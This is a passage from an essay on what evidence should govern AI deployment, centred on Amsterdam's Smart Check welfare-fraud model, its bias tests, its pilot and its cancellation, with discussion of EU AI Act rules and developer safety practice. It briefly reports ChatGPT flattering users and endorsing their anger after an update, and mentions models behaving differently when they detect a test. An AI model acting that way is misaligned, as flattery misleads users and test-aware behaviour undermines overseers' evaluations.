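|---|---|---|
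| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests the opposite. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

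The developers then reweighted each group's past cases in the training data. Afterward, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of wrong flags. But the gap on the last measure in the table grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants on the third measure.

In spring and summer 2023, the city ran the model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and that it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others. Investigations increased, but the chance that an investigation was justified barely changed. According to the city's own account on openresearch.amsterdam, however, the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive.

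The accounts also differ on whether the pilot had a comparison group. Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing the same applications in parallel, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If it did, neither side can show how caseworkers would have handled those applications.

The extra investigations probably happened because the developers had set the threshold too low. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. The new bias against women is harder to explain, and may have been due to chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, it wrongly flagged 12.2% of the women. With 800 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six.

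Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023, and the city council backed him the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It had hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

### What led the city to stop

Groot Wassink relied on the pilot's results, but they counted against Smart Check only because he required the city to be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, acknowledged that nobody could rule out discrimination by the model, and wanted about 12 more months to refine and test it. If the rule had been to continue until somebody proved discrimination, the same inconclusive analysis would have supported de Koning's case for continuing.

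Politics also mattered. Groot Wassink told the council he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that turned out to contain enormous bias, a realistic fear after the childcare scandal. Earlier in November, the researcher Hans de Zwart had also advised the city to stop, because the software risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that the software was needed. The pilot results also supported stopping, so it's hard to tell how much difference his advice made.

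openresearch.amsterdam credits citizen participation with a crucial role. It did change the model's variables. But the Participation Council had called for a halt 20 months earlier, and its main objection was that the city shouldn't profile applicants in this way to catch so few people. No bias test could answer that. De Koning said of the reweighted model that the project could continue because it was fair, so a clean pilot would probably have led to wider use despite the objection. As with many audits, nobody had to act on the Council's verdict.

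The published accounts describe no ethnography, though it would have been useful. The city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to subjective interpretation. Investigators' judgements supplied both the training data and the verdicts on whether a flag was wrong, so the bias tests measured the model against a standard nobody had examined. An ethnographer could have sat with investigators and asked what made an application look suspicious, and whether they read a messy bank statement differently when it came from a single mother.

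Stopping the model didn't make the old process fair. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said the group had always called the existing process discriminatory. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter to the city council drafted in 2024, sets out a plan to add random checks to find out whether bias affects enforcement. The letter also shows that a reassuring score can hide dissatisfaction. People rated the handling of welfare applications 8.0 out of 10 in 2023, but most rejected applicants were dissatisfied. The city abolished the Participation Council in 2024, though Gemeente Amsterdam (2025) refers to an advisory council for the same welfare law.

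### What public rules and frameworks accept as evidence

A system like Smart Check would probably count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. Under Article 60, a developer can test such a system in real-world conditions before putting it on the market. The authorities must approve the test plan, and testing can normally last up to six months, with one possible extension of six more. Participants generally have to give informed consent and can withdraw, and the developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. These rules protect people better than Amsterdam's pilot did, but they also make the evidence less representative, because people who fear an investigation may refuse to take part, while those who urgently need money may feel they have to agree.

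Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies and some private ones to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how they will use it, whom it may affect, what could go wrong, how people will oversee it and what they will do if harm occurs. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as welfare and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

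The Act encourages a public body to involve affected groups but doesn't require it to watch anyone work, so the body could fill in the assessment from its office. The section on oversight would then contain the same kind of promise as Amsterdam's register entry. The body has to update the assessment when the facts change, and it could add field findings then if somebody is collecting them. Deman (2026) argues that the Act leaves a regulatory gap on emergent bias, which arises once a system is in use. The reversal in Amsterdam's pilot, if it was real, may be an example.

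In the United States, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a draft framework from August 2026 for testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which was open for comment until 6 October. An organisation follows four stages to design an assessment from "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to what it wants to measure. NIST intends the framework to assess real-world impact and to suit almost any kind of AI, so an organisation could plausibly make a month of observation one of its events. But the design starts from the organisation's own objectives, so a body like the Participation Council would have influence only if the organisation chose to include its concerns.

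### What AI developers have used

Frontier developers already draw on some evidence from real-world use. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that led ChatGPT to flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), offline tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and withdrew it within days. It then promised to let qualitative signals block a launch even when quantitative results are good.

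Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 uses staff reports as direct evidence in a safety judgement. The model had come close to the limits of the benchmarks Anthropic used to rule out a dangerous level of research automation, so the company also surveyed 18 employees who used the model heavily. None thought it could fully replace an entry-level researcher. This evidence comes from daily work, but it relies on a few people's opinions of a product their employer sells. Those opinions may also be inaccurate, given that the developers in METR's trial misjudged even their own speed.

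Safety frameworks leave room for more ethnographic evidence. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows its safety advisers to request evidence beyond automated tests, including expert consultations and outside studies. An ethnographer could, for example, check whether the staff who monitor a model read its alerts. Both companies were right not to rely on scores alone, but testers' impressions and a staff survey are far less thorough than sustained observation.

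### How much proof to demand

Demanding statistical proof can mean ignoring a warning until the harm has happened. Thiokol's engineers lacked the data to win the argument, and OpenAI's testers had only a feeling. On the same assumptions as before, Amsterdam would have needed about 6,400 applications for an 80% chance of detecting a 22% gap between women and men. Collecting them at the pilot's pace would have taken at least a year, and the model would meanwhile have wrongly flagged about 700 people.

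People remember the warnings that came before disasters and forget the ones that came before uneventful launches. Opponents of a system can pick its most distressing case, and vendors can pick their most grateful user. De Koning thought the Participation Council was too emotional. The ethical-AI consultant Jiahao Chen asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias Amsterdam had made no systematic attempt to correct. A city that rejects software because of one bad outcome may return to a process that produces just as many unrecorded ones.

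The confidence needed depends on the response. If a measure costs *C* and would prevent harm worth *L* if the problem is real, it is worth taking when the probability of the problem satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose the harm from badly fitting software, *L*, would cost a council €100,000. A two-week pause that costs €20,000 and leads to a repair is worth it if the council is more than 20% confident that the problem exists. Cancelling the contract at a cost of €60,000 requires more than 60% confidence. A single well-documented incident may justify the pause but not the cancellation. The formula doesn't determine who sets the monetary value of harm such as a humiliating home visit, and a manager who doesn't have to face one may set *L* too low.

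Sometimes a decision-maker can get more data without putting anyone at risk. Before its live pilot, Amsterdam had experts re-examine flagged applications with no consequences for the applicants. It could have returned to that method after the pilot. The city could also have logged every warning when it arrived, including those that later proved unfounded, to guard against selective accounts.

### Safety claims that fieldwork can't reach

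Fieldwork can't establish that a catastrophic failure is rare enough. Even thousands of site visits can miss a rare breakdown, and some failures are unacceptable even once. Watching people use a chatbot at work also provides little evidence about whether it could help a skilled attacker build a weapon, or whether it behaves differently when it can detect a test. Developers need adversarial testing, technical analysis and strict limits on access to address these risks.

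Fieldwork can still test the assumptions about people in the same safety case. An observer can find out whether the night shift knows how to shut a system down, whether engineers report near misses, and whether a manager has ever stopped a launch because of one. An ethnographer at NASA before the Challenger accident might have noticed that people were accepting damage they would once have called a fault, though fieldwork could not have shown how a rubber seal behaves in the cold.

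### A record for decision-makers

A decision-maker can keep findings in a table, with a column that quotes each claim in its original wording so that reviewers compare the evidence with the first promise rather than a later compromise. Somebody should also sign each response, including a decision to do nothing.

The first three rows below use Amsterdam's findings, with suggested responses and dates. The fourth is invented.

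| Finding | Claim affected | Confidence | Response | Review by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Participation Council advises the city to stop (March 2022) | "Checking applicants this way is proportionate" | High that the Council rejects the claim; bias tests can't settle whether it is right | No live test until the alderman has answered each objection in writing | 1 September 2022 |
| The first model wrongly flags a larger share of non-Dutch applicants | "Wrongful investigations fall equally on all groups" | High for the applications tested | Change the model, then retest it on new applications and on groups the change wasn't meant to help | Before the pilot |
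| In the pilot, the model is 22% more likely to wrongly flag women | "Wrongful investigations fall equally on all groups" | Low to moderate, because chance could explain the gap | Pause live use and collect more cases without consequences for applicants | 1 June 2024 |
| An observer sees an employee approve a flag after reading only the score | "An employee checks every flagged application" | High that "every" is false; low on how often it happens | Withdraw the premise, plant test files and observe another team | One month after the observation |
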